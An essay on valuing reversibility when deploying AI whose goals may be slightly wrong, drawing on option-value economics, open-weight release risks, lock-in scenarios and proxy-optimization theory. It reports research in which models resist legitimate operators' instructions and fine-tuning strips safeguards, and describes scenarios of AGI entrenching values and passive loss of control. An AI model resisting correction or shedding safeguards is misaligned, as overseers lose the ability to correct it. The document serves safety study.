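# Valuing reversibility when an AI's goals may be slightly wrong

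## The decision problem and its origin in environmental economics

A decision is reversible to the extent that whoever made it can later return to where they started, at a cost they can bear. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how much it is worth paying to keep a decision reversible while important facts are still missing. Most of their examples concern forests, rivers and endangered species. The same question comes up when a company or regulator decides how widely to deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose goals may be slightly wrong.

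Suppose an AI system does well on every measure its developer has. It finishes its tasks, users like it, and tests find few problems, but the developer still suspects that the measures differ slightly from what people want. Wide deployment could be hard to reverse because other firms would build on the system, the staff who used to do the work would leave, and the system's outputs would feed into decisions that no one can redo. But waiting would leave people without a useful system.

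A *value specification* defines what an AI system should aim for. It can be a reward function (a rule that scores the system's behaviour in training), a reward model learned from people's judgements, or a written set of principles. The *proxy objective* is the objective the system pursues in practice, which may differ from what its principals (the people it acts for) want. *Optimization power* is how far the system can push the world, or its own behaviour, towards high scores on that objective. *Lock-in* is a state in which correcting a value error has become impossible, or prohibitively difficult or expensive. A *correction option* is the ability to change or withdraw the system after someone has found an error.

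### Parks, dams and the value of waiting

The economic work began with Weisbrod (1964), *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, which discussed services such as national parks, hospitals and urban transit. People need these services seldom and at unpredictable times, and restarting them after a closure is costly or impossible. Someone who skips the park this year pays nothing at the gate but may still want it to be there next year. Ticket revenue therefore understates what the park is worth, and an owner who looks only at revenue may close a park that ought to stay open. Weisbrod called the demand that revenue misses "option demand" and thought it could justify a subsidy or public ownership.

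John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, applied the idea to wild land. In a short magazine article, Krutilla (1967) complained that public agencies settle land disputes one at a time, each time in favour of the majority's taste, until the landscapes a minority treasures are all gone. In his better-known paper of the same year, *Conservation Reconsidered*, he pointed out that preserving a canyon leaves people free to develop it later, while developing it rules out preservation for good, according to a 2016 history by H. Spencer Banzhaf. Cost-benefit studies that left this out were biased towards development.

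The test case was Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the American Northwest. In 1967 the US Supreme Court sent a dam licence back to the Federal Power Commission, telling it to consider whether any dam there was in the public interest. Krutilla joined the new proceedings as an expert in 1969. With Anthony Fisher and Charles Cicchetti, he built a simulation in which the benefits of the wild canyon grew over time while those of the dam shrank, because technology kept producing cheaper substitutes for its power. By Banzhaf's account, a preservation value of $52,000 to $147,000 in the base year was enough to make preserving the canyon worth more than building the dam. The best estimates of the canyon's recreation value exceeded that range.

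Two papers from 1974 gave the problem its lasting form. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can, in some important cases, lower its net benefits, so that an efficient policy restricts the activity somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests, and proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will choose irreversible projects too often. The *irreversibility effect* is the tendency of expected learning to favour choices that keep options open.

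Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, restates the argument as a decision tree. A planner can develop a piece of land now, irreversibly, or preserve it for one period and choose again. The benefits of development are known, but the benefits of preservation may turn out higher or lower than those. If the planner will learn nothing more before the second choice, preserving the land permanently is worth a weighted average of the high and low preservation benefits. If the planner will learn which it is, they can keep preserving when the benefits are high and develop when they are low. This raises the average because the development benefit replaces the low preservation benefit. The gain is the *quasi-option value*, the value of being able to use later information, which exists only if the irreversible step is not taken now.

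The chapter *Quasi-option value*, from a handbook on cost-benefit analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists three conditions that must all hold for delay to be worth anything: uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn. A planner who already knows the benefits has no reason to wait. One who could restore the forest for free should build the road today and tear it up if it proves a mistake. Delay also gains nothing if waiting won't reduce the planner's uncertainty.

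*The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) gives a good example of the kind of new information that can emerge. Botanists found a wild perennial relative of corn in a remote part of Mexico that was due for development. Farmers must replant ordinary corn every year, at a cost of about 150 dollars a hectare. American farmers then planted 28 million hectares, so a successful perennial hybrid might have saved them around 4 billion dollars a year. Fisher and Krutilla call the figure highly conjectural, and it assumes a hybrid that nobody had yet bred. But if the area had been developed before the botanists found the plant, nobody would have known about its potential value.

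None of this depends on a dislike of risk. Mäler's planner compares only averages, whether there is one such plot or a million. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, measures benefits in money, with no extra penalty for variability, and still finds that the quasi-option value is never negative. An AI developer who is neutral about risk can therefore still have reason to hold back. Quasi-option value has sometimes been confused with an older concept called "option value", which is a kind of risk premium. It is the difference between what a person would pay now to keep a park available and the average benefit the person expects from it. This older value does depend on attitudes to risk, and Mäler shows that it can be positive or negative, depending partly on whether the park's benefits rise or fall with the person's income.

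### When the yardstick itself is in doubt

Arrow and Fisher's planner knows what counts as a benefit but is unsure how large the benefit will be. A developer who doubts a value specification is unsure what counts as a benefit, and a theory built for the first kind of uncertainty may not cover the second.

The history of Hells Canyon includes a case of the second kind. In 1958 Krutilla and Otto Eckstein published a study of dams on the Snake River, which Banzhaf places at the frontier of cost-benefit analysis for its time. The study counted hydroelectric power, flood control and navigation, but treated the beauty of the wilderness as outside economic efficiency. Krutilla later conceded the omission with some regret. Better forecasts of electricity demand would never have exposed it, because the error was in what the study counted. The choice of what to count can also matter more than option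 value. The OECD chapter cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which quasi-option value affected the choice between forest and farmland much less than conventional valuation questions did, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world.

A formal bridge between the two kinds of doubt came from choice theory. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose between menus, knowing that they will later pick one item from the menu they chose. Someone with fixed and known tastes has no use for extra items: two menus put together are worth exactly as much as the better of the two. Many people nonetheless prefer the combined menu to either one alone. Kreps proved that choices with this pattern (under certain consistency conditions) look as if the person were uncertain about their own future tastes. In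 symbols, the value of a menu $A$ is

$$V(A) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, \max_{a \in A} U_s(a),$$

where $s$ runs over the possible future tastes, $\mu(s)$ is the probability of each, and $U_s(a)$ is the worth of item $a$ to someone with taste $s$. The person waits to find out which taste they have, then takes the best item by that taste.

Restricted deployment of an AI system gives the developer a menu of at least two options, expanding later or withdrawing, while a full deployment that nobody can undo leaves only one. If each $s$ stands for a candidate view of what the system ought to aim for, the problem has the same structure as Arrow and Fisher's, except that the uncertainty is about values instead of facts. The longer menu is at least as good under every candidate view, so the developer can tell without probabilities that flexibility does no harm in itself. The developer needs probabilities when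 keeping that flexibility means giving something up.

The connection is weaker than it seems, though. In Kreps's set-up, the later taste decides the choice, whether or not it is better than the earlier one. A developer who waits to learn about values is betting that the later judgement will be better informed. But several years of living with an AI system might change what people find acceptable without teaching them anything, in which case their later choice would be no wiser.

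How doubt about values should change present conduct is the subject of Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*. Their first model has a society using up a fixed stock, such as an oil field, that nobody can replenish. At some unknown date, the utility of consuming the resource changes once and for all. With probability $q$ it rises by a fraction $\alpha$; otherwise it falls by a fraction $\beta$. The average change is the factor

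$$\Gamma = q(1+\alpha) + (1-q)(1-\beta).$$

If $\Gamma$ equals 1, so that possible rises and falls balance out, the best rate of consumption is the rate that a society sure of its preferences would choose. When the date of the change is known, society starts out consuming less than this only if $\Gamma$ is greater than 1. The possibility that future generations will care more about the resource is not enough: "we have to believe that on average they will do so."

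This seems to contradict Henry, whose planner should hold back even when good and bad news are equally likely. The two results are compatible because information has option value only when it can change what society does. In the oil model, a change in taste multiplies all utilities by the same number, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Society therefore uses the remaining oil at the same pace whether its taste for oil has gone up or down, and learning which has happened has no option value. Beltratti and colleagues also have a second model, in which people enjoy the stock itself, as they enjoy a standing forest. There a change in taste shifts the balance between using and keeping the stock, so it changes the plan. Society preserves part of the stock for ever, but that part may be larger or smaller than it would be with fixed preferences, and it is smaller if the chance of a rise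 in valuation is small.

This can help a developer decide which doubts about an AI's goals are worth waiting to resolve. If the developer suspects only that everything the system does matters somewhat more or less than the value specification implies, resolving that doubt would not change the ranking of options, so waiting for the answer is pointless. Waiting may be worthwhile if the developer suspects that the system trades honesty against users' approval at the wrong rate, because the answer could lead the developer to retrain or withdraw the system.

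Doubt about future preferences can also act like a lower discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of later benefits. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives this equivalence under certain conditions and finds that option values can be powerful motives for conservation. In the simplest case, a planner who discounts at 3 per cent a year and expects the weight people give to a forest to grow by 1 per cent a year should treat the forest's benefits as if the discount rate were about 2 per cent. Benefits a century away then count for between two and three times as much. The whole reduction in this case comes from the expected rise in weight, as one would expect from the oil model. An AI developer who wanted to use this shortcut would therefore have to argue that people will come to care more about whatever wide deployment destroys, since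 uncertainty about which way their views will change is not enough to justify it.

### Putting rival value systems on one scale

All these models have a built-in common unit of value. Arrow and Fisher's benefits can be measured in money. In the oil model, later utility is present utility multiplied by a number. Rival views about what an AI system should aim for come with no such unit.

Suppose a developer is 80 per cent confident in a value specification based on users' satisfaction, which scores full deployment 10 points above restricted deployment. The developer gives the other 20 per cent to a rival specification that also counts people's ability to manage without the system and scores full deployment 30 points below restricted deployment. The expected difference is 8 minus 6, so full deployment comes out 2 points ahead. But nothing fixes the size of the rival's points relative to the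 first specification's. Although doubling them would not change how the rival ranks the options or gambles between them, the expected difference would become 8 minus 12, putting restricted deployment 4 points ahead.

Kreps's theory has the same gap. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, explains that in such models, choices between menus can't separate how likely a person thinks a taste is from how much weight that taste carries. A person who gives one taste a 10 per cent chance and a weight of 10, and another a 90 per cent chance and a weight of 1, makes the same choices as someone who thinks the two equally likely and weights them 2 and 1.8. Sadowski proposes observing how people choose when menus can depend on a public event that bears on the tastes. In his example, a retailer signs a supply contract whose terms vary with consumer confidence, which is a clue to demand.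 If the clues are informative enough, one can infer the probabilities, and with them the relative weights, from the retailer's choices between contracts. Audit results might serve as such clues for an AI developer. But the method recovers only the weights a person already uses, so it can't supply them for someone who has no idea how to weigh two value systems.

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, or how to act when unsure which moral view is right, call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison. The most natural rule is to average over the views, weighted by their probability, but that requires a common unit, which is missing. Acting only on the most credible view needs no common scale, but the developer would then ignore a 40 per cent chance of a disaster because some other view has 60 per cent. The result also depends on how one counts views, since splitting the leading view into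 two close variants can make its rival the most credible.

Other proposals construct a common scale by stretching or shrinking each view's scores until they have the same range, or the same variance, across the available options. A view on which the choice matters enormously then has no more influence than one on which it hardly matters, and adding an option can change the weights. Voting rules use only each view's ranking of the options, so they ignore how much is at stake, and adding an option can change their result too. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates bargain. A small group of delegates can then concede most questions in order to win the one that matters most to their view. But the outcome depends on the bargaining rules and on what happens if talks fail, and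 there is no agreed way to set either.

None of these has won general acceptance, and it would be unwise to rest a deployment decision on any one of them. A developer can still find out how much the decision depends on the choice of scale. In the example above, full deployment comes out ahead as long as one of the rival's points is worth less than one and a third of the other's. If every exchange rate the developer finds plausible falls on the same side of that threshold, the decision is the same whichever rate is correct. When restriction would sacrifice almost nothing on any view under consideration, the argument from longer menus is enough, and the developer doesn't need to settle the exchange rate. The decision is hard when restriction would sacrifice something significant and the plausible exchange rates fall on both sides of the threshold.

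## Assessing how reversible a deployment is

The argument for holding back depends on how much of a full deployment nobody could undo. This is better judged by how hard it would be to get back to something close enough to the starting point than by a yes-or-no answer, because in one sense nothing can be undone. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that time runs one way, so every loss is permanent if one describes it narrowly enough. If a government builds a highway in May, the land can't be used for anything else that May, even if the government later tears the highway up. Permanence alone doesn't justify special care either, since losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible and few people mind.

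Sunstein thinks environmentalists who worry about irreversibility have two separate concerns. One is lost flexibility, which economists measure by sunk costs, or spending that can't be recovered. A bank deposit is reversible and an advertising campaign is not, while office computers fall in between because they resell for less than they cost. Losses like these justify paying a premium to keep options open. The other concern is the loss of something irreplaceable, such as a species. People make trade-offs over such things, so their value isn't infinite, but Sunstein argues that equating them with a sum of money misdescribes how people value them.

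A developer can use both ideas. The cost of rehiring staff whom an AI system replaced is a loss of flexibility and belongs in the budget. If people stopped passing on a craft or a minority language because an AI system made it seem unnecessary, a budget could not capture the loss. It is better to list such losses separately than to include them in a total. Waiting can also cause permanent losses (see "Checking whether waiting closes other options").

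### Three estimates

Undoing a deployment involves several jobs, and some are much harder than others. For each one, the developer needs to estimate the probability that reversal fails, what it costs if it works, and how long it takes compared with the time needed to notice the error. A simple formula shows how these fit together:

$$\text{expected damage} = hD + (1-p)(hR + C) + pL.$$

Here $h$ is the harm the error does each month, $D$ is the number of months before anyone notices the error, $R$ is the number of months a successful reversal takes, and $C$ is the cost of that reversal. The probability that reversal fails is $p$, and $L$ is the loss from then on if it fails.

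The developer can compare $D$ with $R$ to decide where to spend money. If an error takes a year to notice and a day to fix, a faster fix would help very little, so the money should go into monitoring. Better monitoring helps much less when an error takes a month to notice and five years to fix.

Slow detection also does indirect damage, because $p$, $C$ and $R$ tend to grow while the error goes unnoticed. A hospital that adopts an AI scheduling system could return to its old procedure a week later, but after two years the people who knew that procedure may have left. Developers should therefore estimate all three for the day someone is likely to discover the error, since estimates for launch day will be too optimistic.

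### What would have to be undone

Switching a system off does not undo what it has already done. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, gives examples of actions that take only a few keystrokes but have permanent effects, such as issuing a court sentence, placing a large trade or starting a cancer patient on chemotherapy. Running time is a poor guide to this danger because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a long-running process may stay tightly constrained, while one brief action can have lasting consequences. Sorting a system's actions by type makes more sense. A user can delete a draft email, but getting a payment back may need the recipient's cooperation, and nobody can take back a dose of medicine.

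Li goes too far in also rejecting optimization altogether when errors are unrecoverable. An optimizer that considers only a single choice will undervalue flexibility, but a planner who maximizes expected value over the whole sequence of choices will fully count Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value, because it is a difference between expected values.

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on computers the developer controls. In an open-weight release, anyone can download them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe such releases as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back afterwards. They note that a host can roll out a fix to everyone, while a fix to open weights reaches only those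 who choose to install it. The developer also can't see how people use the model once its weights are released. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which releases open-weight models itself and so has no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

Open weights also have advantages for correction. Outside researchers can examine them and may find errors the developer missed. Users can correct their own copies by retraining them, which a hosted model may not allow. But they can also train the safeguards out. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Removing hazardous material before the main training run seems to last much better, because later training can't reactivate something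 the model never learned, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

How much a release limits later choices also depends on what people can already download, because withholding one model matters less when close substitutes are available. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines marginal risk as the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives an example. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and other leading open-weight models did about as well.

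Developers can also delay the irreversible step of releasing a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach that ties openness to demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues describe a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners tested it first, a wider group then got hosted access, and the full weights came out only after safety evaluations were complete. Until that last stage, the developer could still have changed course.

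Dependence on an AI system can also make a deployment hard to reverse, and it is harder to see than a download. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for a scenario in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that human control weakens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an institution's dependence can sustain a process even when no copy of the model runs continuously, so there may be no single machine to switch off. A practical test is to ask who would do the work next month if the system stopped tonight, and when they last did it.

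Most of the cost of ending this dependence falls on users, so the developer's accounts will understate it. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) builds an economic model of AI releases that separates cheap, reversible "patches", such as price changes and minor fine-tunes, from expensive "pivots" to new base models. That distinction works for the firm's costs, but reversing a patch may take the firm only an afternoon and still be expensive for a customer who has rebuilt a product around it.

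An AI system can also pass its errors on to its successors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work, and calls for research on whether the AI systems that supervise other AI are trustworthy. If a system with a slightly wrong value specification scores the training examples for the next system, the next system may learn the same bias, and deleting the first won't remove it from the second. The developer would have to go back to the last model made without the faulty system's involvement and repeat the work done since. Without records of which system influenced which, the developer might not know which model that is.

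Laws and institutions built around a system change even more slowly. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that values written into AI-run government would stay fixed while people's moral views moved on. That is a projection towards 2049, so it can't settle how likely this is. A related worry has better historical support. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) reviews research in which institutions and values keep each other in place, and differences in values outlast the institutions that produced them. If a law told courts to consult an AI system, repealing it might not stop judges and the public from expecting them to.

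### When training doesn't undo training

A developer who finds a value error will probably try to train it out. Whether this works depends partly on how the model acquired the error. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour from previous fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining (the long initial phase, on huge amounts of text) was far more robust. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that dispositions from pretraining survived later safety training. They also survived ordinary fine-tuning meant to improve capabilities, which left the models' level of misalignment mostly unchanged.

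The order of the later stages matters too. *Value Drifts* (2025) traces models' stances on topics such as immigration and climate change through training. Training on example answers largely set these stances, and later training on people's preferences between answers changed them little. This might only be because ordinary preference data provides a weak signal for changing values, so a deliberate correction could do better.

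*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) provides the most direct test of persistence. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs, to instil beneficial traits. They then trained that model, and a version without the earlier reinforcement learning, to give bad health advice. On a broad test of misalignment, the score worsened by 0.08 for the model with the earlier training and by 0.36 for the one without it. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Such persistence is useful if the traits are the right ones, but it could also make a slightly wrong trait harder to correct.

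Some behaviours also persist more than others. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) finds that models whose safety behaviour is fragile in some respects can still resist a legitimate operator's instructions on particular decisions. Light fine-tuning did not reliably reduce this resistance and sometimes increased it. These findings could all hold even if a model has no desire to keep its goals, and a determined developer may still be able to change those goals. But the findings make it unsafe to assume that one more round of training will fix any problem that turns up.

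Before release, a developer can test whether a value error could be corrected by choosing a plausible one, training a copy of the model to have it, and then trying to train it out. The test should go beyond conversation. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites work in which fixes for misaligned behaviour failed to carry over outside chat-like settings, so a model could pass every chat test and still pursue the old objective when working as an agent.

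### Grading two releases

The table compares two ways of releasing the same widely used model. Each cell grades, in order, the chance that reversal fails, the cost of reversal and the time it takes. The grades are rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of these quantities, and a developer with better information should replace them.

| What has to be undone | Hosted model | Open-weight release |
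|---|---|---|
| Actions already taken | Certain to fail for some actions; cost varies; hours to stop new ones | Certain to fail for the same actions; cost varies; new ones continue wherever copies run |
| Access to the weights | Low, barring theft; cheap; hours or days | Near certain; no payment recovers every copy; no end date |
| Dependence | Moderate; high, mostly for users; months or years | High, because users can keep their copies; lower disruption for users; years |
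| Successor systems | Moderate, lower with good records; high; months | High, because outsiders can train on its outputs or weights unrecorded; unknown; years |
| Institutions and laws | Moderate; high; years | Moderate; high; years |
| Trained goals | Uncertain; cost of retraining; weeks or months, then every user gets the fix | Uncertain; cost of retraining; weeks or months, then only willing users get the fix |

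Suppose it takes six months to notice the error. The developer can cut off access to the hosted model much faster than that, so monitoring is the better investment. Dependence on the same model may take more than six months to reverse, so the developer should pay to keep some alternative working. After the open-weight release, monitoring can still help warn people, but it can't bring the copies back, so most of the useful spending has to happen before release.

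Hosted and open-weight deployments differ less in reversibility than control of the weights alone would suggest. Hosting gives the developer control of the model, but it doesn't bring back staff who have left or repeal a law. A hosted model that a whole economy relies on could be harder to withdraw in practice than an open-weight model that few people use.

Averaging the rows would hide this. If each of six reversals had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be $1 - 0.9^6$, or about 47 per cent. If failures tended to occur together, that chance would fall towards 10 per cent, but a failure would usually involve several jobs at once. A deployment is often partly reversible, and "Calculating the value of waiting to learn" shows how that changes the decision.

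### How small steps add up

A developer might avoid any single irreversible step by expanding gradually, but this helps only if somebody tracks the cumulative risk. If each of 30 expansions adds an independent 2 per cent chance of making the deployment irreversible, the chance that it is irreversible by the end is about 45 per cent. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that small increases in risk can compound across successive open-weight releases, even when each release looks acceptable on its own. They recommend periodic reviews of whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

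One deployment step can also make another harder to reverse. Suppose each of ten departments hands a task to an AI system and plans to borrow staff from the other nine if the system fails. Each plan works if only that department has a problem, but if a flaw affects all ten, none will have staff to lend. A developer should ask what it would take to reverse all the steps together and compare the result with the original position, because a comparison with the previous step will almost always look reassuring.

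People's reluctance to abandon finished work adds to the problem. Sunstein discusses a 1989 ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about a US law that requires agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Breyer observed that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly completed project than one they have barely started. A late study may therefore change nothing, even when the project is still physically reversible. Breyer argued that courts should consider this when deciding whether to halt work until the study is done. For the same reason, it is better to grade an AI deployment before the first expansion, while people are still willing to consider stopping.

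Buhai's model predicts that firms will publish fewer performance and safety signals just before a major release, which is also the step they can least easily reverse. This prediction still needs to be tested against firms' records. If it is right, regulators and other outsiders who rely on voluntary disclosures will be poorly informed when they most need the information.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes a political version of the same process, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can secure its power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40. The point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

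### Could AI make a mistake last for ever?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most ambitious claim about permanence. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would make it feasible to keep many features of a society stable for millions or even trillions of years, though it does not claim that this is likely or desirable. Its definition of lock-in differs from the one used for AI deployments so far. It counts a feature as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run, even if the people in power might still be able to change it but almost certainly won't.

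Institutions usually drift because their members die, their successors want different things, and rules need reinterpretation. MacAskill describes how AGI could remove these causes of change. In his scenario, a dominant power writes a constitution, trains an AGI to understand and enforce it, and gives the AGI control over the police and the military. The power also stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check whether they still follow the constitution.

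Copying errors are a small obstacle. In a discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much redundancy such a system would need. The reply assumed that each stored bit has a $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ chance of flipping on any day. If a computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets them daily to the majority value, an error survives only when at least three copies flip on the same day. A petabyte then has about a 99.99 per cent chance of lasting a billion years intact. Keeping five such stores in different places, to guard against accidents, would take 25 times the original storage. The calculation assumes that a functioning civilization keeps replacing the hardware.

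Error correction preserves whatever is in the file, including mistakes. An AGI could also keep the wording of its goal but lose the meaning. One reader imagined a civilization that accepts a persuasive but faulty argument about how best to achieve its goal, because all its AIs share the same flaw in reasoning. Blocking every such argument could mean giving up philosophy, and perhaps much of technology too, since new technology raises philosophical questions. The authors accepted much of this but thought a careful civilization could repeat its reasoning under varied conditions and have many different people and AIs check it. That would catch some errors, but not those that all the checkers share.

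Other readers questioned whether feasibility was the right question. If the only way to lock in a set of values wastes 99 per cent of the future's potential value, few would choose it. A society that devotes a lot of resources to redundancy might also lose out to rivals that don't, although it could use fewer by protecting only a few crucial files. The authors conceded that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice, but still saw a real chance that the powers would agree on a stable compromise, or that defence would become so much easier than attack that nobody could dislodge anyone else.

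The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to a 2022 book by MacAskill. He points out that firms, cities, nations and software can all outlive people, yet their values still change. He doubts that one power will take over the world, and adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. The comparison with firms is weaker than it looks, since no firm can restore a copy of its founder to check whether its values have changed. Hanson's doubts about a takeover are harder to answer, because the argument for near-permanent lock-in depends on either a dominant power or a very stable balance between several.

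In his newer essay, MacAskill responds to the wider objection that the effects of present choices will fade over time. He argues that past turbulence is weak evidence about the future if its causes are about to disappear, just as a roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but still ends up in one slot. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is his own estimate, and he has no data that could confirm it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add that values could also become fixed through permanently loyal AI supporters or through commitments that nobody can revoke, such as automatic retaliation against an attack.

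A value error that lasts 20 years is bad enough that a company can assess a single deployment without settling what happens in a trillion years. AGI might remove causes of drift that people now rely on to correct their mistakes. Any deployment that gives a system power to enforce rules, choose its own successors or block changes to itself therefore deserves a worse reversibility grade than its immediate effects suggest.

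Hanson warns that preventing lock-in can itself be dangerous, because a central authority strong enough to stop others from locking in their values could lock in its own. Flexibility isn't always good either. Sunstein points out that people sometimes choose to give it up, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A developer who can change a model at any time can also weaken its safeguards under commercial pressure. It may be sensible for developers to make a few binding commitments, such as always keeping a way to shut the system down, while leaving its value specification open to revision.

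## Estimating what a small value error costs

Two value specifications can look equally close to what people want and still differ enormously in the harm they cause. Giving a legitimate concern slightly too much weight may cause a loss of a fraction of a per cent. Leaving a concern out because nobody could measure it can do more harm than the system was ever worth, depending on how hard the system optimizes and how much worse the neglected thing can get.

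### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the state of the world as a list of numbers called attributes. Each attribute measures something a person cares about, and the person's utility $U$ rises with every one. Because resources are limited, a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so at the limit raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The person can change the world only through a robot, and gives it a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then keeps raising its proxy score until it is as close as it can get to the highest feasible score.

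Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

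If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its goal leaves out will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes. This may be tolerable if the minimums are high.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. The condition is that for any level of utility $u$, however low, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, which here means that every attribute is bounded above and below within the set. Some state in the set then has the highest proxy score. The robot can beat that score by taking a bit more from an unmentioned attribute, as long as the floor is low enough to allow it. But any feasible state with a higher score is outside the set, so it must be worse than $u$. Since this holds for every $u$, the outcome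 can be arbitrarily bad under any incomplete proxy if the floors are low enough.

The converse also holds. Without compactness, the robot can optimize some incomplete proxy forever and keep returning to acceptable states. For instance, if utility and the resource limit were both simple sums of the attributes, the robot could trade one attribute for another indefinitely without loss. Compactness usually arises because each further increase in an attribute adds less utility or uses more resources, which makes extreme trades bad.

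The theorem describes where optimization ends, but results can be very good in the early stages. Suppose the recommender starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares sum to 100 and utility is 16. If the system shifts attention evenly from the second pair to the first, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy score rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. A developer who surveyed users near the peak would find excellent results and might therefore continue optimizing.

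### Wrong weights and missing attributes

The same four attributes give a feel for the size of different errors. Suppose that none can fall below zero. A robot that maximizes a weighted sum then sets each attribute in proportion to its weight, so with weights $w_i$ the true utility is

$$U = \frac{10\sum_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}.$$

| Proxy objective | Final state | True utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
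| All four attributes, equal weights | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | None |
| All four, weights 1.1, 1, 1 and 0.9 | 5.49, 4.99, 4.99, 4.49 | 19.95 | 0.25% |
| One attribute omitted | 5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0 | 17.3 | 13% |
| Two attributes omitted | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 29% |

Weight errors of 10 per cent barely matter because, near the best state, moving a little attention from well-being to revenue gains almost exactly as much as it loses. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so weights of 1.2 and 0.8 would cause a loss of about 1 per cent. Even doubling the weight on revenue and keeping the other three unchanged causes a loss of only 5.5 per cent, less than half the loss from omitting well-being.

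The omissions in the table do fairly little harm only because well-being can't fall below zero. The sum-of-squares rule sets that floor, since a negative value would use up attention again. We can change the rule so that each unit well-being falls below zero frees one unit of the budget of 100. With a floor of −20, the robot then has 120 units to divide among the other three attributes, which rise to 6.32 each. Together they gain less than 2 compared with the zero-floor case, while well-being loses 20, so total utility is about −1. With a floor of −100, it is about −75. The robot makes these trades because it doesn't count the loss in well-being.

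For each concern that the value specification leaves out, the developer needs to ask how bad things could get if the system gave it no weight. How much people care about the concern today is a poor guide to this, because people may hardly notice something that is going well.

Small weight errors can also cause large losses when the proxy lacks diminishing returns. Suppose the designers score the attention devoted to each attribute, which equals the attribute squared, instead of the attribute itself, and keep the weights of 1.1, 1, 1 and 0.9. Each unit of attention to revenue then adds 1.1 to the score, however much revenue already gets, so the robot devotes all 100 units to it. Revenue reaches 10, the other attributes are zero, and half the utility is lost. A weight of 1.001 on revenue and 1 on the rest would have the same effect.

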